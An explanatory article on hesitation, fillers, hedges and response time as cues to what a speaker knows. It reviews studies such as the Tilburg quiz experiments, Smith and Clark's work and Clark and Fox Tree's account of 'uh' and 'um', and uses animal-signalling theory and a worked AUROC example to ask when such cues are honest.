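# Hesitation, hedging and response time as signs of what a speaker knows

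## What are these cues, and what would make them honest?

People who are unsure of an answer tend to start late, say "uh" or "um", let their voice rise at the end as though asking a question, or begin with "I think". Listeners use these cues to judge how far to trust the answer. Psychologists of memory and linguists have studied the cues for decades, and biologists who study animal communication have supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing whether such signs can be trusted.

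### Five replies to one question

For *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (2003), Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues at Tilburg University filmed 20 people answering 40 quiz questions from an experimenter they could not see. One question asked who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*, a famous Dutch children's book. The right answer is Fiep Westendorp; Annie M.G. Schmidt wrote the text. One speaker simply gave Westendorp's name. Another said "uh" before the name and paused briefly in the middle of the surname. A third waited a moment and then asked, "Isn't that Annie M.G. Schmidt?" A fourth had "no idea". A fifth said "uh", named Westendorp as the writer, and said of the drawings, "No, I don't know."

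Researchers call such a reply an answer if it offers a candidate, right or wrong, and a nonanswer if it doesn't. The last reply is a nonanswer, although the speaker had the right name and was wrong only about that person's job.

Those five replies contain almost every cue of interest. Response latency is the time between the end of the question and the start of the reply. Swerts and colleagues recorded only whether the speaker responded at once or took some time. A delay may be silent, like the one before the wrong guess about Schmidt, or filled with a sound such as "uh" or "um", which linguists call a filled pause or a filler. Either kind of pause can also occur within the reply, like the silent one inside "Westendorp". Disfluency is the wider term for any break in the flow of speech, including repetitions, restarts and drawn-out sounds as well as pauses.

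Disfluency has many causes besides doubt about a fact. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, begin with a British academic who had to say whether a colleague was headed for the top. He could have answered in one short sentence, but he replaced his first verb, went back, repeated the word "if" and used four fillers. He may have known exactly what he thought and still had trouble putting it into words. Clark and Fox Tree say a speaker can use a filler to convey that he is searching for a word, deciding what to say next, or wanting to keep the floor, so a listener who takes every "uh" as a sign of ignorance will make mistakes.

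Rising intonation, pitch that goes up at the end of an utterance, is part of prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. For intonation, the Tilburg team noted only whether each reply ended high or low, because they could not consistently tell the rise of a real question from the rise people use when reading out a list. The speakers were filmed, so the team also noted eyebrow movements, smiles, shifts of gaze and odd faces.

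A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think", "maybe" or "I guess". None of the five replies contains a plain hedge. The nearest is "Isn't that...?", which weakens the claim by phrasing it as a question. Unlike the other cues, hedges are made of words, so they survive in a written transcript, while a response time or a rise in pitch is lost unless somebody records it.

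### Feeling sure and being right

The cues reflect a state that listeners cannot observe, usually called the feeling of knowing (FOK). This is a person's own sense, usually given as a rating, that they know an answer or would recognise it. The psychologist J. T. Hart tested it in two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, reported in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965). People tried to recall answers, predicted whether they would recognise the ones they had failed to recall, and then took a recognition test. Their predictions were fairly accurate. Swerts and colleagues followed the same pattern. After the quiz, they asked the speakers every question again, and the speakers rated how sure they were of recognising the right answer among several, from 1 ("absolutely not") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The speakers then took a multiple-choice test.

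*Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory* (Schacter, 1983) describes two ways people can judge whether they would recognize an answer they cannot recall. A fan who cannot name the New York Yankees' second baseman in 1962 may still remember that he caught the final out of that year's World Series, and so correctly predict that his name would look familiar. Someone with no interest in baseball can correctly predict that the name would not look familiar, without searching their memory for it.

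People's predictions of whether they would recognise a word they can't recall are better than chance, but not by much. In one of Schacter's experiments, 16 students learned 72 pairs of words, tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first, and said yes or no to whether they would recognise it among six. Soon after learning, they recognised 66% of the unrecalled words they had said yes to and 52% of those they had said no to. After a week, the figures were 44% and 32%. So they had rejected many words that they knew well enough to pick out.

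This gap is why confidence, or how sure the speaker is, should be kept separate from accuracy, or whether the answer is right. The guess about Schmidt sounded unsure and was wrong, so a listener would have been right to doubt it. But a speaker can also be sure and wrong. In the Tilburg quiz, even the wrong answers had an average FOK of 5.29 out of 7, against 6.55 for the right ones.

A listener who hears "Annie M.G. Schmidt" said promptly and with level intonation therefore assumes both that the delivery reflects the speaker's confidence and that this confidence is a sign the answer is correct. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

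### Cue, signal and index

Biologists face a similar problem with frogs and peacocks. A female frog cannot weigh a male, but she can estimate his size from his croak, since larger males tend to have deeper croaks. All males would gain from sounding large, so why does the croak remain informative?

The first step towards an answer is a distinction between cues and signals. In biology a cue is a trait that others can use as information although it did not evolve for that purpose. A signal did evolve, or persists, because it informs others to the sender's benefit. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, give the case of a bird's tail. The tail itself exists for flight and is no signal, but its length becomes one if selection has pushed it past the aerodynamic optimum in order to influence onlookers. (Psychologists use "cue" more loosely, for any feature that a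 listener can go by, whatever its origin.)

An index is a signal that the sender cannot fake because the quality it advertises produces it. Pitch is the standard example. Long vocal cords vibrate slowly and large animals tend to have long ones, so a small animal has trouble sounding deep. Searcy and Nowicki add that the constraint is seldom absolute, since an animal could grow an outsized voice box if it devoted enough resources to it. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry's *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* also compares signals that take too much to fake with signals that cannot be faked.

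A signal can be an index of knowledge, just as it can be an index of body size. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, describes a type of index whose production is tied to what the sender knows. Saying the name "Fiep Westendorp" comes close to this, because only someone who knows the name can say it, barring a lucky guess. Speed alone is much weaker evidence, since a person with the wrong name ready can say it just as fast, and a listener who doesn't know the answer won't hear the difference.

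If a slow search through memory delays speech whether the speaker likes it or not, response time starts as a cue in the biologist's sense, and it resembles an index to the extent that the speaker cannot hide the delay. The status of fillers is disputed. Clark and Fox Tree hold that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words, which speakers plan like any others, using "uh" to announce a minor delay and "um" a major one. They reject the view that "uh" is an involuntary symptom of trouble. They call these words signals in the sense of the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom a signal is an action by which one person means something for another. A peacock's tail, which biologists call a signal, involves no such intention. The dispute matters for trust because a speaker who can choose to say "um" can presumably also choose not to.

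Hedges are the opposite of an index, because nothing about the sound of "maybe" ties it to doubt, and "certainly" takes no more effort to say. Biologists call such signals conventional, and where sender and receiver have different interests, they look for a penalty imposed by receivers. Animals may attack a bluffer, or remember a deceiver and ignore it afterwards. For people, the equivalent would be a reputation for being sure and wrong. Swerts and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, mention a milder incentive with the same effect, which is that speakers who showed little confidence look less foolish when their answer turns out to be wrong.

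A listener can rely on any of these features only if three conditions hold. First, the feature must vary with what the speaker knows, so that people who do not know sound different, often enough, from people who do. Second, listeners must read the difference correctly. Third, sounding knowledgeable must be difficult for someone who does not know, or leave them worse off. A feature is an honest signal if it meets the first condition dependably enough for others to act on it safely. The third condition keeps it honest once speakers have something to gain by pretending.

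The cost in question is the cost of faking, which an honest sender need not bear. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) show how this works with a mathematical model of courtship in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*. In the model, the tail length best suited to flight rises with a male's quality. A poor male who grows the tail of a good one must depart further from his own best length than the good male does, so faking costs him more. If the best length rises steeply with quality, honest males hardly need to exaggerate and can signal at almost no cost. Speech may have a similar structure. Speaking fluently is easy for a person who knows the answer, so how well fluency indicates knowledge depends on how hard it is for someone who is guessing.

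Searcy and Nowicki require only that a signal be "honest on average", meaning that the receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it. They also distinguish deceit, where the sender gains from the false impression, from error. The fluent speaker who sincerely believes that Schmidt drew the pictures is in error, but the fluency is an honest sign of the speaker's confidence.

### A worked example

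To illustrate the value of a moderately strong cue, suppose a speaker answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, hesitating on 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7 | 12 | 19 | 37% |
| Fluent | 63 | 18 | 81 | 78% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

Hesitation lowers the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 37%. Fluency raises it only to 78%, because most answers are fluent, including 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

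The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the strength of the cue in one number. It is the probability that the cue ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If we draw one wrong and one right answer from the table, the cue ranks them correctly when the wrong one is hesitant and the right one fluent, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. They tie when both are hesitant (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) or both are fluent (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54), for a total of 0.58. A tie counts as half because the listener can only guess, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. With a graded cue, such as latency in seconds, ties are rare, and the AUROC is the probability that the wrong answer took longer to begin than the right one.

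Psychologists apply the same measure to people's own confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that plain correlations between confidence and accuracy can shift with a person's rating habits. An AUROC depends only on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, not on whether someone generally prefers high or low ratings. *Measuring metacognitive performance* lists this independence from rating preference as the main advantage of the AUROC.

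Even with the AUROC fixed at 0.65, whether a listener should act on the cue depends on how often the speaker is right. Suppose a listener must accept or reject each answer in the table. Accepting everything gives 70 correct decisions. Accepting the fluent answers and rejecting the hesitant ones gives 63 + 12 = 75, so the cue passes the test of being honest on average. Now suppose the speaker knows more and gets 90 out of 100 right, while hesitating at the same rates on right and wrong answers. The AUROC is unchanged, but 9 of the 13 hesitant answers are now right. Rejecting them all gives 81 + 4 = 85 correct decisions, compared with 90 for accepting everything. The hesitant answers are still the ones most worth checking, if checking takes little effort.

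If the original speaker, who gets 70 of 100 answers right, learns to fake fluency by never hesitating, all 100 answers come out fluent. The share of fluent answers that are right falls from 78% to 70%, although the speaker knows as much as before. The AUROC drops to 0.5, so fluency no longer helps tell right answers from wrong ones.

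## Do people who hesitate know less?

The hesitation rates in that example were made up. Most of the real measurements come from one experimental design, which the psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark used in *On the course of answering questions* (1993) and several teams have since copied. Smith and Clark wanted to know what causes disfluencies when people try to answer difficult questions.

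They asked 25 students 40 factual questions each, in individual conversations. When asked which sport awards the Stanley Cup, one student paused for 1.4 seconds, said "um", paused for another second and said "hockey". The students then gave their feeling-of-knowing (FOK) ratings and took a multiple-choice test, an order that the Tilburg team later copied.

Every right answer was a single word, so, as Clark and Fox Tree point out, the students had no syntax to plan. A student who needed several seconds to say "hockey" was not working out how to build a sentence, whereas the British academic who used four fillers may have been.

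Smith and Clark argued that in conversation a plain answer implies that the speaker is sure of it, so a speaker who isn't sure should show doubt. They based this on Grice, whose rules for cooperative talk include not saying what you believe to be false. In *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, Krahmer and Swerts (2005) took the results to suggest that answering a question involves at least two processes: searching memory and monitoring how the search is going.

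### Slower answers, faster "I don't know"s

The lower a student's feeling of knowing (FOK) for a question, the longer the student took to answer it. Low-FOK answers also ended more often on a rising pitch and more often included "uh" or "um", hedges such as "I guess" and "I think", and other face-saving comments. But students said "I don't know" faster when their FOK was lower.

Students took much longer to answer when they said "um" than when they said "uh". Clark and Fox Tree report that the average time from the end of the question to the start of the final answer was 2.23 seconds with no filler, 2.65 seconds with "uh" and 8.83 seconds with "um". The silence after the filler was also longer for "um", at 4.12 seconds compared with 1.00 second for "uh". Clark and Fox Tree conclude that students could estimate, before finding an answer, how long they would need to find it.

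That is a reasonable reading of the silence after the filler, but the same figures allow a simpler one. Subtracting that silence from the total time suggests that students who said "um" had typically spent nearly five seconds by the end of the filler, compared with under two for those who said "uh". This estimate is rough, since some students will have said other things in between. After five seconds of searching, a student already has good evidence that the search is going badly, and may not need any special ability to predict a delay.

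The first experiment in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (Brennan and Williams, 1995) repeated Smith and Clark's whole procedure, with general knowledge questions, FOK ratings and a recognition test, and replicated their results. The evidence for a difference between "um" and "uh" is weaker. Clark and Fox Tree cite a similar result from Barr (1998), but Brennan and Williams, who went on to test listeners, found no support for a contrast in meaning. The Dutch researchers therefore did not try to distinguish the two fillers.

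### The Dutch figures

The quiz by Swerts and colleagues at Tilburg is the most detailed of the replications. The 20 speakers, 11 men and 9 women, were students and colleagues at the university. The team told them that the aim was to find out how hard the questions were, for use in later research, and promised a small prize to whoever got the most right. Some questions came from the Dutch version of a standard intelligence test for adults and the rest from Trivial Pursuit. Each question, such as one asking for the capital of Switzerland, called for a one-word answer. The experimenter sat behind a screen so that the speakers couldn't see any facial reactions.

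This produced 800 responses, of which 704 were answers and 96 were nonanswers. The FOK ratings fell in the order one would hope for.

| Response | Number | Mean FOK (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 575 | 6.55 |
| Wrong answer | 129 | 5.29 |
| Nonanswer | 96 | 3.03 |

FOK is about recognising the right answer, but when a speaker has already offered an answer, the rating is close to a rating of confidence in that answer. A speaker who has just wrongly proposed Annie M.G. Schmidt expects to find her on the list and tick her name, so the rating can be high even when the answer is wrong. The ratings also predicted results on the multiple-choice test, where the mean FOK was 6.17 for questions that speakers got right and 3.84 for questions they got wrong.

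Four people then labelled the recordings for each cue, following a written protocol and without using the FOK ratings. The next table gives the mean FOK for responses with and without some of these cues.

| Feature | Answers with it | Answers without it | Nonanswers with it | Nonanswers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before responding | 5.24 | 6.54 | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| Filler | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
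| High pitch at the end | 6.08 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Eyebrow movement | 5.74 | 6.46 | 3.61 | 2.85 |
| Upward gaze | 5.94 | 6.47 | 3.92 | 2.41 |
| Odd face | 5.17 | 6.37 | 3.17 | 3.02 |

The original table has the "present" and "absent" headings the other way round, almost certainly because of a printing error. According to the paper's text, each feature went with lower FOK in answers and higher FOK in nonanswers, as in the table above. The mean for all answers, 6.32, is an average of the delayed and prompt answers weighted by their numbers, so we can calculate the share that were delayed. It is about 17% with the headings above and 83% with the headings as printed. The higher figure is hard to believe of people who found most of the questions easy.

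Among the audible cues, delay marked the largest difference in FOK, 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. The difference was about half as large for fillers and about a quarter as large for final pitch. All three differences were statistically significant, as were those for the visual cues. Still, delayed answers had a mean FOK of 5.24, well above the middle of the scale. Speakers who hesitated in this quiz were usually less certain but still fairly confident.

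Swerts and colleagues also counted how many of the marked features each response contained and correlated the count with FOK. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For answers it was −0.42, so the more of these features an answer contained, the less sure its speaker tended to be. The count accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in FOK (the square of the correlation), so a listener relying on it would misjudge many individual answers. FOK also tended to be lower for answers with more words (a correlation of −0.34) and for answers during which the speaker's gaze wandered more (−0.31).

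### A slow "I don't know"

For nonanswers, all of these correlations change sign. FOK correlated with the number of marked features at +0.46, with the number of words at +0.40 and with gaze shifts at +0.35. Mean FOK was 3.81 when speakers took a while to say "I don't know" and 2.40 when they said it at once. When they used a filler first, it was 5.00, a little below the mean for wrong answers.

Swerts and colleagues explain this by what the speaker is doing during the delay. People who have the answer ready give it quickly, and people who know nothing about the subject can say so just as quickly, as in Schacter's baseball example. People who think they probably know the answer take time to search their memory. Some find a candidate they don't fully trust and give a slow answer with low FOK. Others find nothing and give a slow nonanswer with high FOK, because they still feel that they would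 recognize the answer if they saw it. The two groups sound alike because both have been searching.

On this account, hesitation is a sign that a speaker is searching for an answer. People who search before answering are less certain than those who answer at once, but people who search before giving up have something to search for, unlike those who give up at once.

The hesitant nonanswer that named Fiep Westendorp as the writer is a good example, although the speaker might have ruled her out in the multiple-choice test because they thought she was the writer.

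The recognition scores suggest that this hidden knowledge was common. Speakers got 575 of the 800 questions right in conversation and 717 right on the multiple-choice test. Even if they got every question right that they had answered correctly before, they must have recognised at least 142 of the 225 answers they had got wrong or failed to give. That is 63%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The published figures don't separate wrong answers from nonanswers, so we can't tell how many of the recognised answers came from people who had said "I don't know". Still, a questioner has some reason to wait or offer a few options after a long pause and "I don't know", and much less reason after an instant "no idea".

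### Comparing speakers with themselves

The two tables above have a statistical problem because they treat the 800 responses as independent, although they came from 20 people who gave 40 each. Suppose one speaker drawls, pauses before every answer and modestly rates nearly everything 5, while another answers quickly and rates nearly everything 7. In their combined answers, longer delays will go with lower FOK, even if neither speaker's delays are related to what that speaker knows. A listener who learned from this pattern to trust fast talkers would be responding to differences in temperament.

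Smith and Clark had already pointed out that such responses aren't independent. The remedy is to calculate each speaker's correlation separately and average the results. Krahmer and Swerts did this for 800 adult responses, apparently from the same Tilburg recordings, since the counts of right answers, wrong answers and nonanswers are identical. They used a reduced list of six features and rescaled FOK to run from 0 to 1.

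Krahmer and Swerts found nearly the same main result. The average correlation between FOK and the number of marked features was −0.41 for answers. For nonanswers it was +0.69, though they could calculate it for only 13 of the 20 speakers. Delays and fillers again went with lower FOK in answers. An average speaker's delayed answers had a mean FOK of 0.75, against 0.93 for prompt ones, a gap of about one point on the original scale. Answers with a filler had a mean of 0.81, against 0.93 for those without. In nonanswers, the mean was 0.71 with a filler and 0.37 without, and 0.60 with a delay and 0.31 without.

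Other cues did worse. The gap for smiling during an answer, small but significant in the pooled data, was no longer significant. Rising pitch in nonanswers had seemed to add more than a point to FOK. Compared within speakers, it made no difference (0.52 either way), although this comparison included only five people. Krahmer and Swerts think few speakers have reason to say "I don't know" as a question, since they hardly need to ask someone else whether they know.

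The two cues that consist of taking time hold up best under the stricter analysis, for both kinds of response. Rising pitch holds up only for answers, with a smaller gap (0.84 against 0.91).

### Do children do the same?

Hesitation should appear early in life if it is simply a by-product of a slow search, but it might take years to appear if people learn to display doubt for the benefit of others. Krahmer and Swerts put 30 easier questions, such as who discovered America, to 21 Dutch children aged seven and eight. The children rated their feeling of knowing (FOK) by choosing among five faces, from sad to smiling.

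The children's ratings were about as sensible as the adults', averaging 0.96 for right answers, 0.54 for wrong ones and 0.36 for nonanswers on the 0-to-1 scale. As with the adults, slow answers had a lower mean FOK (0.74) than prompt ones (0.94). But fillers, among the better cues in adults, made no significant difference, and the reversal for nonanswers did not appear. The correlation between FOK and the number of marked features was −0.39 for the children's answers and a negligible +0.08 for their nonanswers.

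One might expect this split between delays and fillers if a slow search automatically causes delay and "uh" is partly a learned habit. But the split was found in only one group of 21 children, and a larger study in English didn't support the finding about fillers. West, Baer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue to Their Own Confidence?*, adapted Smith and Clark's method for 60 children aged five to eight, whom they questioned over video calls. The children named animals, answered questions such as what baby swans are called, and judged which of two patches had more dots. After each pair of questions, they said which of their two answers was better. This avoids a known problem with rating scales, on which young children tend to say that they are very sure of almost everything.

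The children produced more fillers and hedges, and took longer to start speaking, both when they were wrong and when they gave the answer they later passed over as the weaker one. For fillers and hedges, the link with confidence disappeared when confidence and accuracy disagreed. West and colleagues also scored "I don't know" as a wrong answer. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means their results can't show whether English-speaking children show the reversal that Krahmer and Swerts did not find in Dutch children.

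### Some reasons for caution

The samples are small, and the responses of interest are a small part of them. Speakers in the Tilburg quiz gave 61% of the questions the maximum FOK of 7 and got 72% right in conversation, so they averaged between six and seven wrong answers each and fewer than five nonanswers. The figure of 5.00 for nonanswers with a filler is based on about 16 utterances, if one works backwards from the averages as before. The direction of the reversal is credible, since Smith and Clark had found it for response time and Brennan and Williams replicated their study, but its size is very uncertain.

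Easy questions may also make the cues seem more reliable than they would be elsewhere. When most answers come to mind at once, any delay stands out. In a hard exam or a technical meeting, where nearly everybody needs time to think, a pause is presumably weaker evidence of who knows the answer. Easy questions could also have the opposite effect, because so many ratings at the top of the scale leave little room for FOK to vary, which tends to lower correlations. These data don't show which effect is larger.

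Another weakness is that the Tilburg labellers decided by ear whether a speaker had "taken some time", whereas Smith and Clark timed their speakers in seconds. The labellers didn't use the FOK ratings, which rules out the most obvious kind of bias. But they did hear the replies, and a labeller who knew that Schmidt was the wrong answer could have been a little readier to notice the pause before her name.

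These findings are meant to be about conversation, but the speakers couldn't see the person asking the questions. Yilmaz and colleagues note in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* that both Smith and Clark and the Dutch team hid the listener so that the listener's visual cues couldn't influence the answers. People who can see each other may well use their faces and hands to signal some of what they would otherwise signal with an "um". The prize probably shaped the replies as well. It rewarded right answers without penalizing wrong ones, so speakers had good reason to offer doubtful guesses. A witness in court, or an employee talking to a manager, might hold back such a guess or say it with more conviction.

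The hardest problem to get round is that speakers rated their feeling of knowing after they had responded. Somebody who has just spent eight seconds groping for a name is likely to remember the struggle, and may give a lower rating because of it. The rating would then partly reflect the hesitation, and the correlation between the two would overstate how well hesitation reveals a sense of knowing that was there beforehand. For nonanswers, the same memory might raise the rating ("I was so close"). Asking for the rating first wouldn't be a clean solution, because it would give people time to search before they spoke and so change the delay that the experimenters want to measure.

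## Why does doubt slow speech down?

Speakers may rate their knowledge lower because they remember struggling to answer, or they may struggle because they already feel unsure. Deciding between these explanations requires studying what happens between a question and its reply.

Clark and Fox Tree took most of their evidence on fillers from the London–Lund corpus, a set of conversations among British adults that linguists recorded between 1961 and 1976. Most of the speakers were academics who did not know about the microphone. In one recording, somebody asks a man called Burton what he pays for a certain kind of work. After a brief silence, Burton says a long "um", pauses, says "well", says a long "uh" and goes quiet for about three times as long as before. Then he apologises, says "I ought to know this", and answers "I think it's about one fifty an hour".

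### From question to reply

Burton first has to understand the question. This usually takes little time, though an unclear question will slow down even a person who knows the answer.

He then searches his memory for the figure. Most of the delay that goes with doubt begins here, and listeners notice it because they expect a prompt answer. Burton also keeps track of how the search is going. When he says "I ought to know this", he means that he hasn't found the figure yet but feels that he knows it. This monitoring lets him decide whether to keep looking, offer what he has or give up. He keeps looking until he has a figure that he half trusts.

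Next he has to put the answer into words. In the psycholinguist Willem Levelt's model of speaking, which Clark and Fox Tree adopt, speakers work out a message, find the words and grammar for it, and then pronounce them. Speakers add hedges while they are choosing words, and Burton uses two, "I think" and "about". They must be choosing a rising intonation at about the same point, because they have to settle on the tune before pronouncing the last word.

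Planning also causes delays that have nothing to do with doubt. In the London–Lund conversations, speakers produced 43 fillers for every 1,000 opportunities at the start of a phrase, where they had the most to plan, 27 after its first word and 13 later on. Ian Finlayson reviews many such findings in *Testing the Roles of Disfluency and Rate of Speech in the Coordination of Conversation*, his 2014 doctoral thesis at Queen Margaret University. In one study, Stanley Schachter and colleagues observed 47 university lecturers. All were about equally disfluent in interviews on neutral topics, but when lecturing, those in the humanities used more fillers than those in the natural sciences. Schachter's team had predicted this because there are more ways to say "beauty" than "atom", so a lecturer who says "um" may be choosing among many suitable words.

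The last step is speaking, where people also differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Clark and Fox Tree cite the linguist Frieda Goldman-Eisler, who found that slow talkers pronounce their words about as fast as anyone else and are slow because they pause more.

These steps overlap. Burton started talking long before he had an answer, so his response latency, measured to the first sound, was short even though he took a long time to give the figure. Smith and Clark timed responses to the start of the final answer, so their method would have captured his delay.

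### How ease produces both speed and confidence

Burton may judge that he ought to know by what comes to mind when he tries to retrieve the answer. The Israeli psychologist Asher Koriat proposed this accessibility account in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993). In his account, the more comes to mind, and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing (FOK). Koriat rejected the idea, which Hart's experiments had encouraged, that people have an inner monitor that can check whether an item is in memory before they manage to retrieve it.

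Koriat had people memorise meaningless strings of four letters, recall as many of the letters as they could, and rate how likely they were to recognise the whole string. Ratings rose with the number of letters people produced, whether or not the letters were right. This is a problem for the idea of an inner monitor, since a monitor with access to the stored string ought to have discounted the wrong letters. The ratings still predicted recognition, because most of the letters people recalled were correct. So people can have a fairly accurate sense of what they know without special access to it, provided that what comes to mind is usually true.

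On this account, delay and low confidence go together because a difficult memory search causes both. When a name comes to mind easily, the speaker can start early and also feels sure of it.

The account also explains why a slow "I don't know" goes with a stronger feeling of knowing (FOK) than a quick one. A failed search may still turn up a first letter, the rhythm of a name or the cover of a book, and these fragments strengthen the feeling even though they don't answer the question.

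The ease with which a name comes to mind can also make a wrong answer feel right and sound fluent. A Dutch reader asked who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke* is likely to think of Annie M.G. Schmidt, because she wrote it.

If Koriat is right, people build much of their feeling of knowing while they search for an answer, so a rating taken after a long search should reflect how hard it was. A rating taken before the search would have to depend on something else, such as how familiar the question's words are. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (2025) allows a comparison of the two. Begüm Yılmaz and colleagues gave 50 young adults 40 general knowledge questions. The participants rated their feeling of knowing as soon as they saw each question, thought aloud while working on it, and then rated their confidence in their answer.

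Participants who were more disfluent while thinking aloud were less confident afterwards. But disfluency was unrelated to their initial FOK ratings or to whether their answers were right. This fits the idea that hesitation and low confidence both result from the search. Smith and Clark and the Tilburg team collected FOK ratings after a first attempt at the question, so those ratings may be more like the later confidence ratings in Yılmaz and colleagues' study than the initial FOK ratings.

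Hearing themselves stumble may also make people less confident. The study can't rule this out, because it measured disfluency but did not manipulate it. It also had people think aloud, and people who talk their way through a problem have more reasons to say "um" than people who give a one-word reply. This may have hidden a link between disfluency and accuracy that would appear in ordinary answers.

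By contrast, participants who gestured more were more confident in their answers, and the relation was stronger when they were also more disfluent. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that gesturing may make speaking easier and that speakers may take this ease as a sign that they are doing well. Koriat's account would predict much the same.

### The case for "um" as a word

Clark and Fox Tree argue that people fill a delay with sound, instead of waiting in silence, because the sound helps the listener. One of their speakers, Alan, has to name a recent novel he has read. He says "I've recently read", with a filler in the middle and another at the end, then "oh", then *Lord of the Flies*. If he had fallen silent at the end instead, the interviewer might have thought that he was distracted or had given up on the answer. By using a filler, Alan signals that he is still working on it.

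Clark and Fox Tree propose that speakers watch their own plans for delays worth mentioning. When speakers spot one, they choose "uh" or "um" according to how serious the delay looks and fit the filler into the sentence. Delays in the middle of a phrase are more worth mentioning than delays between phrases, where listeners expect a pause. They don't assume that people do this knowingly, and compare it to the choice between "the" and "a", which speakers make constantly without noticing.

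Their main evidence is that "um" and "uh" differ more in the delays that follow them than in the delays that come before. In the London–Lund corpus, delays followed 61% of the "um"s and only 29% of the "uh"s, but came before 41% and 34%. This helps with a doubt about Smith and Clark's quiz, where students who said "um" had already searched for so long that they could easily guess more delay was coming. In ordinary conversation, speakers who said "um" had not been delayed much more beforehand than speakers who said "uh", yet they went on to pause more often and for longer.

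Pronunciation provides finer evidence. Speakers often attach a filler to the word before it, so that "and uh" comes out as "an-duh". When they attach one to "the", they say "thee-yuh", with the full vowel that "the" usually has only before another vowel. They must therefore have planned the "uh" before finishing "the". Clark and Fox Tree never heard anyone attach a filler to the word after it, which makes sense if the speaker hasn't yet found that word.

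Fillers also differ between languages, as words do. Japanese speakers use *eto* and *ano*, and Spanish speakers use *este*, which also means "this". People can hold fillers back. The Columbia University lecturers in Schachter's study averaged 5.18 fillers a minute in interviews and 3.23 in lectures, though they paused more when lecturing. In one experiment, people who spoke in time to a metronome cut their fillers from about nine a minute to two without speaking more slowly. In another, people used fewer fillers the drunker they got. That is hard to explain if fillers are merely a sign of trouble, since drink presumably makes speaking harder.

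Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Clark and Fox Tree also note that the recorded inaugural speeches of US presidents from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um", but presidents prepare those speeches in advance and have little left to plan. The evidence from pronunciation shows that speakers plan their fillers, but not that they mean something by them. English speakers also plan ahead when they say "an" before "apple", and they aren't telling anyone anything by it. The contrast between "uh" and "um" could also be a difference between a weaker and a stronger form of the same symptom.

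Speakers also warn of pauses inconsistently. Even before long pauses in the middle of a phrase, where a warning would be most useful, they said "um" 21% of the time, "uh" 10% of the time, and neither 69% of the time.

### Three tests for a designed signal

The psychologists Martin Corley and Oliver Stewart reviewed the evidence in *Hesitation Disfluencies in Spontaneous Speech* (2008). They concluded that listeners are very sensitive to fillers, but found little sign that speakers produce them on purpose. They regarded fillers as side effects of trouble in planning.

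Evidence that speakers use more fillers when they have trouble speaking cannot show whether fillers are signals or symptoms, because both views predict it. Finlayson illustrates this with Grice's observation that spots can mean measles although the patient means nothing by them. A doctor can still diagnose measles from the spots. To tell signals from symptoms, Finlayson borrowed three criteria that Tanya Kraljic and Susan Brennan proposed in 2005 for deciding whether speakers design a feature of speech for their listeners. Speakers must produce the feature regularly and spontaneously in conversation, listeners must be able to interpret it, and it must vary with the speaker's intentions towards the listener or in the situation.

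Kraljic and Brennan had applied the criteria to sentences such as "Put the dog in the basket on the star", which can mean that the dog is already in the basket or that it should go there. Speakers lengthened different words depending on which they meant, and listeners used the difference. But speakers did this just as much when the objects in front of the listener left only one possible meaning. Their timing met only two of the criteria.

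Finlayson reached the same conclusion about hesitations. His review found strong evidence that they meet the first two criteria. They regularly accompany unpredictable words, long sentences and uncertain answers, and listeners draw sensible inferences from them. He tested the third criterion with his own experiment.

Twenty-four native speakers of British English named blurred drawings laid out in a grid. For half of the session they worked alone, believing that the recordings would help engineers build a speech synthesiser. For the other half they named the drawings for a partner behind a partition, who had to arrange cards to match. The partner, who was working for Finlayson, used unusual names for some of the pictures, such as "pail" for a bucket. Participants started using these names too, so they were adjusting some of what they said to their partner.

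Pictures that were hard to name raised the odds of hesitating almost sevenfold, but having a partner present made no significant difference. Participants said "uh" or "um" 24 times when alone and 26 times with the partner. If fillers exist to keep a listener informed, it is odd that people use about as many when alone.

The experiment recorded only fifty fillers from 24 people, too few to reveal a modest effect, and most of the hesitations were silent pauses or drawn-out sounds. Finlayson also pooled the results with those of an earlier version of the experiment and estimated that a partner raised the odds of hesitating by about 25%, but the margin of error is wide, from roughly 15% lower to more than 80% higher. He concedes that taking turns with a partner wasn't much like conversation, since each person knew when to speak and roughly what to say. He also considers whether people say "um"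 when alone out of habit, because they spend most of their lives talking to others.

His second test used the Map Task Corpus, a larger and more natural set of recordings in which one person describes a route on a map so that another can draw it. Some pairs could see each other and some could not, and speakers worked with both friends and strangers. Finlayson reasoned that people who could not use their eyes to keep their turn would use more fillers, but they did not. Whether the partner was a friend made no difference either. Filler use did depend on who had the harder job, with the person giving directions having about twice the odds of producing a filler as the person following them.

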